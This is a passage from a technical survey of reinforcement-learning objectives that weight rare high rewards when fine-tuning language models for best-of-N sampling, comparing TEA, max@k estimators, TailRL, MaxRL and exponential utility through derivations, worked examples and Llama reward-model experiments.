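The correction reduces the bias bound to order $\sqrt{\log N}/m^2$. The variance bound stays at order $(\log N)/m$, but with a larger constant. Each of the first 40 completions belongs to all four prefixes. If every prefix gave a completion the same raw weight, the total multiplier for each of these 40 would be $64\sum_j w_j/n_j$, which is zero by design. The multiplier would be 2.93 for completions 41 to 48, 3.13 for completions 49 to 56, and 1.94 for the last eight. The best answer in the group could therefore count for three times as much as usual or for almost nothing, depending only on when the model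 generated it. If the tail statistics were known, this effect alone would nearly triple the variance. In practice, the prefixes have somewhat different estimates, so the weights on the first 40 completions don't cancel exactly.

The theorem's version also splits each group in half, estimating the tail statistics from one half and computing the gradient from the other, so each calculation uses only half the completions. The version used in training skips this split.

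Li and colleagues compared the estimators in a simulation where the true gradient is known. Rewards came from a standard normal distribution, and the "model" had two parameters, one that changed the probability of rewards above 1.0 and one that changed it for rewards above 1.5. They set $\alpha = 0.25$ and $N = 128$. The true gradient has a length of about 0.60. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the number of prompts per batch at which the two estimators have equal mean squared error.

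| $m$ | TEA bias | Prefix-TEA bias | TEA variance | Prefix-TEA variance | Break-even prompts per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 1.144 | 5,500 |
| 512 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 | 0.012 | 0.447 | 4,600 |
| 1,024 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.006 | 0.199 | 8,500 |
| 2,048 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 | 0.003 | 0.096 | 9,300 |

The correction works as intended with 512 or more completions, removing at least 80% of the bias. But the variance is more than thirty times TEA's at every sample size. Using eight prefixes instead of four lowers the variance by about a fifth at $m = 512$, which still leaves it far above TEA's.

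TEA's bias here is only 3.5% of the gradient's length at $m = 256$. Prefix-TEA would need about 5,500 prompts per batch, or 1.4 million completions per update, to beat it at that group size. In the language-model runs, which used groups of 64, plain TEA did slightly better. TEA is therefore the sensible default unless the batch is very large.

### Choosing the tail fraction

A larger $\alpha$ gives more completions for estimating the tail, but it also extends the Gaussian assumption further down the reward distribution. At $\alpha = 0.4$ the assumption would cover the upper 80% of rewards, and reward distributions are often skewed or have several peaks over that range.

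A small $\alpha$ can leave too few completions in the tail for the tail scale to have any effect. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $m = 16$, the tail holds two completions. Both are equally far from their average, so the two squared terms in the raw weight cancel, and the best completion's weight is its lead over the second-best completion, divided by $\alpha$. The target $N$ then has no effect. With one completion in the tail, every weight is zero. TEA therefore needs $\alpha m$ greater than 2, and preferably much greater.

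Li and colleagues used a narrower tail in their earlier work on forecasting best-of-N reward. They assumed that the top 20% of rewards was Gaussian and fitted the curve to the top 10%, to avoid irregularities near the boundary. Using the top 10% here would leave two completions in a group of 16 and seven in a group of 64. TEA's default of 0.25 keeps four and 16, but requires a stronger assumption. The default is a reasonable compromise, though there is no direct evidence that it is the best value, because the experiments varied $m$ and $N$ but not $\alpha$.

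Tangri and Calliess (2026) faced a similar choice in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which deals with safety problems where the aim is to keep the probability of a very bad outcome below some small limit. Estimates based only on the worst outcomes became unstable as the limit shrank. They instead used the mean and variance of all outcomes, together with an inequality that holds for any distribution with a finite variance. This uses every sample, but the resulting bound is conservative because it has to hold for any tail shape. Assuming a Gaussian shape is less conservative, but it underestimated the risk in their experiments.

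### Choosing the target N

The experiments don't support the theoretical prediction that the target $N$ should equal the number of completions the deployed system will draw. Li and colleagues trained the small Llama model with targets of 128, 256 and 512, using 64 completions per prompt each time. The table gives the gain over GRPO in reward-model points, for systems that return the best of 32 to 512 completions.

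| Target $N$ | $\tilde c_N$ | Best-of-32 | Best-of-128 | Best-of-256 | Best-of-512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.48 | 1.52 |
| 256 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 512 | 3.6 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

A target of 128 gave the largest gain in every column, even for a system that draws 512 completions. Li and colleagues conclude that the target controls how strongly training emphasizes the tail, and attribute the decline above 128 to the trade-off between bias and variance in finite groups.

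That explanation seems incomplete, because changing the target has little effect on the weights. For policy A, raising the target from 128 to 512 increases the weight from 15 to 18 at the 99th percentile and from 42 to 53 at the 99.9th. In the group of sixteen above, the best completion's advantage would rise from 32.3 to 36.8, and the other advantages would change in proportion. The error bounds grow by 13% and 29%. None of these changes would lead us to expect the best-of-128 gain to fall by 80%.

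Variation between training runs could account for part of the decline. The reported confidence intervals, 1.31 to 1.83 for a target of 128 and 0.10 to 0.51 for a target of 512, come from resampling the evaluation prompts, so they don't measure variation between runs. A target of 128 is currently the best-supported setting for $m = 64$, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

### Ties, narrow tails and outliers

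TEA produces no update when all the rewards in the tail are equal, even if the group contains clearly better and worse answers. Luo and Delage noted the same problem for the tail mean. A judge that gives whole-number grades could easily cause it, for example by giving a 9 to each of the best four answers.

Near-ties at the top can have the same result. Suppose the best four grades in a group of sixteen are 10, 10, 10 and 5. The three perfect answers are 1.25 above the tail mean, while the threshold is 3.75 below it. With $\tilde c_N = 2.7$, the loss from reducing the spread outweighs the gain from raising the mean, so the perfect answers get negative raw weights. Step 4 then sets all the weights to zero, whereas tail-mean training would have reinforced all three perfect answers.

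Rewards of 0 and 1 follow the same pattern. In a group of sixteen with $\alpha = 0.25$, a single correct answer has a raw weight of about 10, and two correct answers have a weight of 4 each. With three or more correct answers, the update vanishes, even though most of the group's answers may still be wrong.

In TEA, a narrow tail gives small weights even though the formula divides by $\hat\sigma$, because $\hat\sigma$ comes from the same rewards as the squared deviations in the numerator and shrinks with them. The floor therefore mainly prevents division by zero. GRPO-Z, by contrast, divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns even tiny reward differences into full-sized advantages. The floor matters more in the theorem's version of Prefix-TEA, where one half of the group supplies $\hat\sigma$ and the other supplies the rewards. Without the floor, an unusually small $\hat\sigma$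 from the first half could produce huge weights.

An outlier has the opposite effect. If the best completion in the group of sixteen had a reward of 50 instead of 10, its GRPO advantage would be about 45 and its TEA advantage about 420. TEA would give each of the other completions −28, including the one with a reward of 7, which GRPO would still reinforce slightly. GRPO-Z would cap the outlier's advantage at 3.9.

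The imbalance grows with group size. For a reward far above all the others, TEA's advantage is about 10 times GRPO's when $m = 16$ and about 24 times when $m = 64$. The update averages over prompts without rescaling their contributions, so one such completion can dominate the update for the batch.

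## Other objectives that give more weight to rare high rewards

TEA can optimize for the best of 128 completions while sampling only 16 or 64 per prompt, because it assumes a Gaussian tail. However, it gives some good completions negative raw weights, and it fails when rewards are 0 or 1. Several other methods favour rare high rewards without assuming a tail shape. Most of them share one form and differ only in how much weight they put on each level of reward.

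### Weighting levels of reward

Suppose that rewards are never negative, and let $p(\tau)$ be the probability that a completion's reward exceeds the level $\tau$. A completion with a reward of 7 exceeds every level from 0 to 7, so its reward equals the length of the range of levels it exceeds. Averaging over completions gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \int_0^\infty p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

If rewards can be negative, the same identity holds after subtracting the lowest possible reward. The mean counts every level equally. Ramasubramanian and colleagues write other objectives in the same form by applying a function $\phi$ to the probability:

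$$J_\phi = \int_0^\infty \phi(p(\tau))\,d\tau, \qquad \nabla_\theta J_\phi = \int_0^\infty \phi'(p(\tau))\,\nabla_\theta p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The derivative $\phi'(p)$ is the *level weight*. It measures how much the objective gains when a level that a fraction $p$ of completions exceed becomes slightly easier to exceed. Since $\nabla_\theta p(\tau) = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}\{R > \tau\}\,S]$, the gradient is an ordinary policy gradient with a transformed reward:

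$$\nabla_\theta J_\phi = \mathbb{E}[w(R)\,S], \qquad w(u) = \int_0^u \phi'(p(\tau))\,d\tau.$$

A completion's weight is therefore the sum of the weights of the levels below its reward. If no level has a negative weight, a completion with a higher reward never gets a lower weight.

The tail mean fits this form. It equals the threshold plus the average excess over it, $\mu = r + \frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}[\max(R-r,0)]$. The threshold is the integral of 1 from 0 to $r$, and the expected excess is the integral of $p(\tau)$ from $r$ upwards, so

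$$\mu = \int_0^r 1\,d\tau + \int_r^\infty \frac{p(\tau)}{\alpha}\,d\tau = \int_0^\infty \min\!\left(1, \frac{p(\tau)}{\alpha}\right)d\tau.$$

The last step works because $p \ge \alpha$ at levels below the threshold and $p \le \alpha$ at levels above it. The level weight is $1/\alpha$ where $p < \alpha$ and zero where $p > \alpha$. Summing this weight over levels up to a reward $u$ above the threshold gives $(u-r)/\alpha$, the tail-mean weight derived earlier.

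For max@k, the highest reward among $k$ completions exceeds $\tau$ unless all $k$ rewards are at or below $\tau$, so $\phi(p) = 1-(1-p)^k$ and the level weight is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. TailRL, the method of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, uses $\phi(p) = \log p$, which gives a level weight of $1/p$.

The tail-shaped reward fits less neatly. Its slope gives a level weight, for levels above the threshold, of

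$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[1 + \frac{\tilde c_N(\tau-\mu)}{\sigma}\right].$$

This depends on how far the level is from the tail mean, not only on $p$. For any one policy, each level has its own $p$, so we can still list the weights against $p$, but the list generally changes with the policy. It stays the same only if the tail's shape does. For a Gaussian tail, $\mu + \tilde c_N\sigma$ exactly equals one fixed member of the family, whose weights are in the third column below.

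| Share of completions above the level, $p$ | Tail mean, $\alpha = 0.25$ | Tail-shaped, $N=128$ | max@4 | max@128 | TailRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −5.4 | 2.0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 0.0002 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 27 | 3.9 | 36 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 44 | 4.0 | 113 | 1,000 |

The mean gives every level a weight of 1. In every column but the last, the weights average 1 over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, so giving rare levels more weight means giving common ones less. TailRL's weight is at least 1 everywhere, so it gives rare levels more weight without giving common ones less than the mean does. The tail-shaped reward is the only objective here with negative level weights.

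With rewards of 0 and 1, the probability of exceeding any reward level between 0 and 1 is the success probability $p$. The objective is then $\phi(p)$, and $\phi'(p)$ is the weight on a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$. In *RSPO*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) use opportunity cost to explain why the weight under pass@k falls as $p$ rises. If half of all completions are correct, ten attempts all fail less than once in a thousand times, so probability is better used elsewhere. At $k=8$, prompts with a success rate below 26% get a larger update than under mean-reward training, and the rest get a smaller one.

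### Estimating max@k from subsets of a group

The simplest way to train for max@k is to sample $k$ completions and multiply all their score functions by the highest reward among them. This gives an unbiased gradient estimate, but a poor completion gets the same credit as the good one sampled with it. Zhang and colleagues call this problem "hitchhiking", and it gets worse as $k$ grows because more poor completions then get credit for each high reward.

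Better estimators sample $m$ completions, with $m$ larger than $k$, and average over every subset of size $k$. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, or PKPO, show that a program can do this without listing the subsets. After sorting the rewards from lowest to highest, the $i$-th is the maximum of exactly $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ subsets, since the other $k-1$ members must come from the $i-1$ completions below it. The estimate of max@k is therefore

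$$\frac{1}{\binom{m}{k}}\sum_{i=k}^m \binom{i-1}{k-1} R_{(i)}.$$

Similar counts give each completion's weight in the gradient. The weight of completion $i$ starts with its own reward times the number of subsets in which it is highest. Each higher-ranked completion $j$ then adds its reward $R_{(j)}$ times $\binom{j-2}{k-2}$, the number of subsets that contain $i$ and have $j$ as their maximum. The whole calculation takes a sort and one pass through the group.

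*The Best of N Worlds* (Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) derives the same weights in a way that extends to reused batches. Many training programs make several updates from one batch, so the later updates use completions from a slightly outdated model. The exact correction multiplies each subset's maximum by $k$ probability ratios, one per member, which makes the sum over subsets impractical to compute. Since the ratios are usually close to 1, the paper keeps only the first-order terms.

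#### Three baselines

The raw weights need a baseline, and the choice is delicate because every weight depends on the whole group. Walder and Karkhanis prefer to subtract, within each subset, the highest reward among the other $k-1$ members. What remains is the completion's *marginal contribution*, the amount by which it raises the maximum:

$$A_i = k \cdot \text{average of } \max(R_i - M,\, 0),$$

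where $M$ is the highest reward in a set of $k-1$ other completions, and the average runs over all such sets. The max@k weight in RSPO works out to the same quantity. It is zero for the lowest $k-1$ completions, because a completion can be the best of $k$ only if at least $k-1$ others are no better.

Marginal contributions are never negative, so the update never pushes directly against a bad completion. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, point out that this leaves avoidable noise in the estimate, since the weights always average more than zero unless all the contributions vanish. Their method, MaxPO, subtracts a second baseline, namely the average marginal contribution of the other completions, calculated as if completion $i$ had never been sampled. The result simplifies to

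$$A_i = k\,(u_i - v_i).$$

Here $u_i$ is the average maximum over subsets of size $k$ that contain completion $i$, and $v_i$ is the same average over subsets of size $k$ that don't. These advantages sum to zero in every group. At the end of training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters at $k=2$, the estimated gradient variance was 77% lower than with PKPO.

Takashiro and colleagues show that a simpler procedure, subtracting the group mean from the raw weights of Bagirov and colleagues, gives the MaxPO advantages multiplied by the constant $1 - k/m$. At $k=1$ this constant is $(m-1)/m$, the factor by which GRPO differs from the leave-one-out baseline. The shortcut doesn't work for marginal contributions. In a test with a known gradient, averaging up to a million groups kept reducing the error of PKPO and MaxPO, but the error stopped falling when the baseline was the plain average of the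 other completions' marginal contributions.

#### Why k cannot exceed the group size

Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased estimator of pass@k exists with fewer than $k$ samples. This is because pass@k is a polynomial in $p$ of degree $k$, and the expected value of any statistic computed from $m$ right-or-wrong outcomes is a polynomial in $p$ of degree at most $m$. MaxPO needs one more completion than the others because computing $v_i$ requires a full subset that leaves out completion $i$.

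The estimate is poor even at $k = m$, because only one subset exists and only the best completion gets credit. Zhang and colleagues varied $m$ from 4 to 32 with $k$ fixed at 4 and found that $m = 4$ was the worst on every dataset. They recommend an $m$ of at least $2k$.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a biased estimator that works for any $k$. It substitutes the observed success rate for $p$ in the weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. When $k$ is large, the resulting weight can be far too small. For example, if the true success rate is 1% and the target is pass@128, the correct weight is 36. But a group of 16 completions with at least one correct has an observed success rate of at least 1/16, which gives a weight of at most 0.035, about a thousand times too small.

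### OrderGrad and the top M of K

Max@k uses only the highest reward in each subset. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, generalize it by letting the developer choose a weight for every rank. If $R_{(1:K)} \le \dots \le R_{(K:K)}$ are the sorted rewards of $K$ completions, the objective is

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^K \eta_j\, R_{(j:K)}\right].$$

Giving every rank a weight of $1/K$ produces the mean, and putting a weight of 1 on the top rank alone produces max@K. Putting weight on the lowest ranks makes training cautious, and putting it on the middle ranks makes training insensitive to extremes. The estimator extends the MaxPO formula to every rank. For each rank, it takes the average reward at that rank over subsets containing completion $i$ and subtracts the average over subsets without it. The estimator is unbiased for any weights if $K$ is smaller than $m$. The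 weights on sorted rewards can be precomputed, so the extra work takes about a millisecond per group, even for 10,000 samples.

*Top-M@K* averages the best $M$ of $K$ completions, so it is the finite-sample relative of the tail mean with $\alpha = M/K$. Its level weight follows from a counting argument. Moving one completion above a level raises the average of the top $M$ only if fewer than $M$ of the other $K-1$ are already above it. The weight is therefore

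$$\phi'(p) = \frac{K}{M}\,\Pr\big[\text{at most } M-1 \text{ of } K-1 \text{ completions exceed the level}\big].$$

For $M=1$ this is the max@K weight, $K(1-p)^{K-1}$. As $K$ grows with $M/K$ fixed, the probability approaches 1 for $p < M/K$ and 0 for $p > M/K$, which gives the tail mean's weight.

Top-4@16 corresponds to $\alpha = 0.25$. Its weight falls gradually, from 3.8 at $p=0.1$ to 1.8 at $p=0.25$ and 0.07 at $p=0.5$, while the tail mean's weight drops from 4 to 0 at $p=0.25$. This difference matters most when rewards are 0 or 1. For a prompt with a 30% success rate, the tail mean with $\alpha=0.25$ gives no update, but Top-4@16 gives 1.2 times the mean-reward update.

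The top-4@16 objective also came up in the earlier discussion of TEA's bias. The unbiased estimator described there needs only 16 completions, but OrderGrad needs at least 17 because its baseline leaves one out.

Choosing $K$ involves a trade-off. Parmas and colleagues estimated the gradient of the average of the worst 20% of rewards in a one-dimensional problem with a known answer. A larger $K$ brought the objective closer to the true tail average but increased the variance of the estimate. Raising $M$ for a fixed $K$ should lower the variance because more completions contribute.

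### TailRL and MaxRL

The methods above all need a chosen number of completions or a chosen tail fraction. TailRL needs neither. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it maximizes

$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

the average log-probability of exceeding a threshold drawn uniformly at random. Ramasubramanian and colleagues motivate the objective with an imaginary audit. The auditor sets many evenly spaced thresholds, draws a separate completion for each, and passes the model only if every completion exceeds its own threshold. The probability of passing is the product of the separate probabilities, so its logarithm is their sum, and dividing by the number of thresholds gives the integral in the limit. The completions have to be separate because a single completion that exceeded the highest threshold would exceed all the others too.

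The logarithm connects this objective to best-of-k. For $p$ above zero,

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The term $(1-p(\tau))^k$ is the probability that none of $k$ completions exceeds $\tau$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is $1 - V_k$, where $V_k$ is the best-of-k value. Substituting gives

$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{V_k - 1}{k}, \qquad \nabla_\theta J_{\text{TailRL}} = \sum_{k=1}^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta V_k.$$

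TailRL trains for every best-of-k at once and weights each by 1/k, so best-of-2 counts half as much as the mean (k = 1) and best-of-3 counts a third as much.

A group of $m$ completions gives unbiased estimates only up to best-of-$m$, so the sum has to stop there. The level weight is then $(1-(1-p)^m)/p$ instead of $1/p$, and it can't exceed $m$. At $p=0.001$, a group of 16 gives a weight of about 16 instead of 1,000. Sampling more completions per prompt therefore changes the objective as well as reducing the noise. Stopping the sum also keeps the objective finite, whereas the full objective is minus infinity whenever the model has no chance of reaching the highest rewards.

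The estimator is remarkably simple. At each level of reward, it divides one unit of credit equally among the sampled completions that exceed the level. With the rewards sorted from lowest to highest, the credit accumulates gap by gap:

$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{R_{(i)} - R_{(i-1)}}{m-i+1}.$$

The denominator is the number of completions at or above rank $i$. The update multiplies each completion's score function by its $\omega$ minus the group's average $\omega$. The lower end of the reward scale does not affect the result, because levels below the worst completion add the same credit to every completion and subtracting the average removes it.

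The uniform threshold is still a choice. Ramasubramanian and colleagues show that favouring some thresholds over others is equivalent to stretching the reward scale at those thresholds. Stretching it near the top gives more weight to excellent completions, but the method doesn't specify how far to stretch it.

#### MaxRL, for rewards of 0 and 1

With rewards of 0 and 1, TailRL reduces to a slightly earlier method, MaxRL, which Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, derived by treating correctness as data to be predicted. Supervised learning usually maximizes the log-probability of the right answer, and MaxRL does the same for the probability $p$ that a completion is correct. Its gradient is

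$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,S]}{p} = \mathbb{E}[S \mid \text{correct}],$$

the average score function over correct completions. The estimator averages over the correct completions in the group, so it divides by the number of successes where REINFORCE divides by the number of samples. In terms of advantages, the program subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by it:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\bar R}.$$

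If no completion is correct, the program skips the prompt. GRPO-Z divides by the standard deviation instead, a small code change that changes the objective.

| Correct completions out of 16 | GRPO | GRPO-Z | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 3.9 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.07 |

The table shows the advantage of each correct completion. MaxRL puts much more weight on rare successes than GRPO-Z does. On easy prompts, GRPO-Z's weight on a prompt rises again as $p$ approaches 1, while MaxRL's falls towards 1. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that the extra weight on easy prompts contributes to sharpening, but leave the question to future work.

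### Exponential utility

All the objectives so far, apart from the tail-shaped reward, set a level's weight by how rarely completions exceed it. *Exponential utility* sets it by the size of the reward. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use the objective

$$J_\kappa = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\kappa R}\big].$$

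The exponential objective approaches the mean reward as $\kappa$ goes to zero and the maximum possible reward as $\kappa$ goes to infinity. For small $\kappa$, it is roughly the mean plus $\kappa/2$ times the variance. *Beyond Expectation* (Jonnalagadda, Namboori et al., 2026) shows this for reinforcement learning in general. The full exponential always increases with reward, whereas rewarding variance alone would favour terrible completions as well as excellent ones.

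The method of Jiang and colleagues, RS-GRPO, replaces the GRPO advantage with

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\frac{e^{\kappa R_i}}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_j e^{\kappa R_j}} - 1\right).$$

*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, the search for a single excellent solution described earlier, also trains with an exponential-utility objective.

The weight on reward level $\tau$ is $e^{\kappa\tau}/\mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa R}]$. This weight depends on the value of $\tau$, so the right $\kappa$ depends on the units and spread of the rewards. For normally distributed rewards with mean $a$ and standard deviation $s$, the objective is $a + \kappa s^2/2$, whose derivatives with respect to $a$ and $s$ are 1 and $\kappa s$. For best-of-N, these derivatives are 1 and $c_N$, so the two gradients agree when $\kappa s = c_N$. Setting $\kappa = 2.6$ targets roughly best-of-128 on a prompt where $s=1$, about best-of-6 where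 $s=0.5$, and best-of-10,000 or more where $s=1.5$. Max@k targets the same N on every prompt, whatever the spread.

Rewards of 0 and 1 have a fixed scale, so this problem disappears. Jiang and colleagues argue that exponential utility then has an advantage over most pass@k methods, whose updates vanish on prompts the model usually solves. At a success rate of $p=0.95$, a prompt's weight is 0.45 under exponential utility with $\kappa=2$, compared with 0.0005 under pass@4. For large $\kappa$ the weight becomes nearly proportional to $1/p$, so the method approaches MaxRL with a smaller learning rate.

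Jiang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a choice among 100 actions. The best action has a reward of 1, but the policy starts out concentrated around another with a reward of 0.6. Mean-reward training stayed at 0.6, as did exponential utility with $\kappa$ below 4. With $\kappa$ of 4 or more, the policy found the best action. They also prove that a mean-reward update can make the best action less likely, because a good but suboptimal action that is already common can gain probability faster and probabilities must add up to 1. A large enough $\kappa$ always makes the best action more likely, but beyond some point a larger $\kappa$ slows progress because the factor $1/\kappa$ shrinks the update.

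### The sixteen completions again

The group used to illustrate TEA had sixteen rewards: 10, 7, 6, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −2 and −2. For max@4, the average maximum is 10 over subsets of four that include the best completion and 5.16 over subsets of four that don't. The best completion's MaxPO advantage is therefore $4 \times (10 - 5.16) = 19.3$.

TailRL gives the best completion all the credit for the gap from 7 to 10, half the credit for the gap from 6 to 7, a third for the gap from 5 to 6, and so on down to a fourteenth for the gap from −2 to 0. The total is 4.70, which is multiplied by 16 to match an update that averages over the group, giving 75.2. Subtracting the group's average scaled credit of 12 leaves 63.2.

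| Reward | GRPO | max@4, PKPO and RSPO | max@4, MaxPO | TailRL | Exponential, $\kappa=0.5$ | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.25 | 21.4 | 19.3 | 63.2 | 17.1 | 32.3 |
| 7 | 4.25 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 15.2 | 2.3 | −2.2 |
| 6 | 3.25 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 0.6 | −2.2 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −2.2 |
| 4 (two) | 1.25 | 1.8 | −1.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −2.2 |
| 3 (two) | 0.25 | 0.7 | −2.3 | −4.8 | −1.4 | −2.2 |
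| 2 (two) | −0.75 | 0.2 | −2.7 | −6.8 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| 1 (two) | −1.75 | 0.04 | −2.8 | −8.4 | −1.8 | −2.2 |
| 0 (two) | −2.75 | 0 | −2.8 | −9.7 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| −2 (two) | −4.75 | 0 | −2.8 | −12.0 | −2.0 | −2.2 |

MaxPO and TailRL both reinforce the best four completions, while TEA reinforces only one. The second-best completion gets 59% as much reinforcement as the best under GRPO, 34% under MaxPO, 24% under TailRL and 13% under exponential utility. Max@4 gives the worst eight completions almost the same weight, since none of them is likely to be the best of four. TailRL still weights them differently, because the first term in its sum of best-of-k gradients is the gradient of the mean reward.

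TailRL's advantages are also several times larger than GRPO's, so, as with TEA, the same KL penalty restrains its updates less.

### Settings and outliers

If the best reward were 50 instead of 10, its advantage would be 45 under GRPO, 179 under MaxPO and 663 under TailRL. The advantage grows most under TailRL because the best completion gets all the credit for the gap between its reward and the next highest. Under exponential utility, by contrast, a completion's advantage can never exceed $(m-1)/\kappa$, or 30 here, because its share of the sum of exponentials can't exceed 1. Once the best completion is far ahead, raising its reward further has almost no effect.

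That limit protects a single update, but it doesn't make the objective robust. If the probability of very high rewards falls slowly as the reward increases, as in a Pareto distribution, $\mathbb{E}[e^{\kappa R}]$ is infinite, and training then optimizes an objective that depends on the group size.

The choice of method depends first on how $N$, the number of completions at deployment, compares with $m$. If $N$ is at most about half of $m$, max@k estimators target the right quantity directly and need no assumption about the tail. If $N$ is larger than $m$, TEA is the only method here designed to target that quantity, and its accuracy depends on the Gaussian assumption. TailRL suits a developer who doesn't know $N$ or expects it to vary. The last column below shows how much the best completion's advantage grows per extra point of reward when that completion is already far ahead of the rest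 of a group of 16.

| Method | What to fix in advance | Limits | Extra advantage per extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Nothing | None | 0.94 |
| Tail mean | $\alpha$ | No update from a tail of equal rewards | 3.75 at $\alpha = 0.25$ |
| TEA | $\alpha$ and $N$ | Gaussian tail; more than two completions in the tail | About 10 at $\alpha=0.25$, $N=128$ |
| PKPO, RSPO | $k$ | $k \le m$ | $k$ |
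| MaxPO | $k$ | $k \le m-1$ | $k$ |
| OrderGrad, Top-M@K | $M$ and $K$ | $K \le m-1$ | $K/M$ |
| TailRL | The reward scale | Reaches only best-of-$m$ | 15, or $m-1$ |
| MaxRL | Nothing | Rewards of 0 or 1 | No outliers possible |
| Exponential utility | $\kappa$, matched to the spread of rewards | Target varies with each prompt's spread | Near 0; advantage capped at $(m-1)/\kappa$ |

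## Tail training against mean training on reward-model scores

All published tests of TEA come from Li and colleagues, who compared it with mean-reward training on open-ended chat prompts. In their main experiment, TEA's best-of-128 reward was 1.57 points higher than GRPO's. But GRPO-Z, which also trains on mean reward, scored 0.98 points higher than GRPO, so only the remaining 0.59 points can reasonably count as a benefit of targeting the tail.

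### The main experiment

The model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, and 34,994 of them were used for training. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the completions in both training and evaluation. Training ran for 450 steps with 64 completions per prompt, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a KL penalty of 0.1. TEA used its default settings of $\alpha = 0.25$ and a target $N$ of 128.

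Every 25 steps, Li and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 128 validation prompts and averaged the ten best rewards per prompt. They kept the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with the highest average. They then drew 256 completions for each of 250 held-out prompts. To measure best-of-N reward, they split the 256 completions into groups of $N$ and averaged the highest reward from each group.

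Besides GRPO and GRPO-Z, they tested five rivals designed for best-of-N:

- BoN-max mean reinforces only the best completion in the group, in proportion to its lead over the group mean.
- BoN-max second does the same with the lead over the runner-up.
- BoN mean uses the max@32 weights of Bagirov and colleagues, standardized within the group.
- Chow BoN-RL reinforces the best completion from one half of the group and uses the other half for a correction.
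- CAT-BoN multiplies each GRPO-Z advantage by a weight that rises steeply with the completion's rank. It is based on *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026).

All methods used the same learning rate and KL penalty. Their advantage values differ greatly in size, so these settings may have suited some methods better than others. Petersen and colleagues, by contrast, tuned each method separately in their formula-search experiments. The reward-model comparison also leaves out MaxPO and TailRL, which appeared later.

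| Method | Single answer | Best-of-8 | Best-of-32 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-128 | Best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −1.13 | 6.73 | 9.80 | 11.03 | 12.15 | 13.27 |
| Best of the five rivals | −0.80 | 7.08 | 10.16 | 11.40 | 12.51 | 13.54 |
| GRPO-Z | 0.45 | 7.69 | 10.68 | 12.00 | 13.12 | 14.21 |
| Prefix-TEA | 0.40 | 8.03 | 11.11 | 12.40 | 13.59 | 14.55 |
| TEA | 0.58 | 8.24 | 11.30 | 12.57 | 13.72 | 14.75 |

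The next table gives the gains over GRPO with 95% confidence intervals, which again leave out variation between training runs.

| Method | Gain at best-of-64 | Gain at best-of-128 | Gain at best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five rivals | 0.36 (0.17 to 0.57) | 0.36 (0.13 to 0.61) | 0.26 (−0.05 to 0.58) |
| GRPO-Z | 0.97 (0.76 to 1.19) | 0.98 (0.72 to 1.26) | 0.93 (0.61 to 1.30) |
| Prefix-TEA | 1.37 (1.15 to 1.60) | 1.44 (1.18 to 1.70) | 1.28 (0.98 to 1.60) |
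| TEA | 1.54 (1.31 to 1.77) | 1.57 (1.31 to 1.82) | 1.48 (1.18 to 1.77) |

Giving BoN mean 128 training completions per prompt instead of 64 left it level with GRPO, with a gain of 0.04 at best-of-128.

Reward scores have no natural unit, so we convert the gains into numbers of completions. Interpolating between the measured values, we estimate that the GRPO model would need about 360 completions per prompt to match the TEA model's best of 128, and the GRPO-Z model would need about 190.

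The gains are spread across many prompts. At best-of-128, TEA beat GRPO on 78% of prompts and the best competing method on 70%. TEA's completions were about 3% shorter than GRPO's, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

### How much of the gain comes from the tail

GRPO-Z is the most informative control because, like GRPO, it has no preference for the upper tail. The table splits TEA's gain over GRPO into the part GRPO-Z also achieves and the rest.

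| Difference in reward | Single answer | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 | Best-of-128 | Best-of-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEA over GRPO | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.57 | 1.48 |
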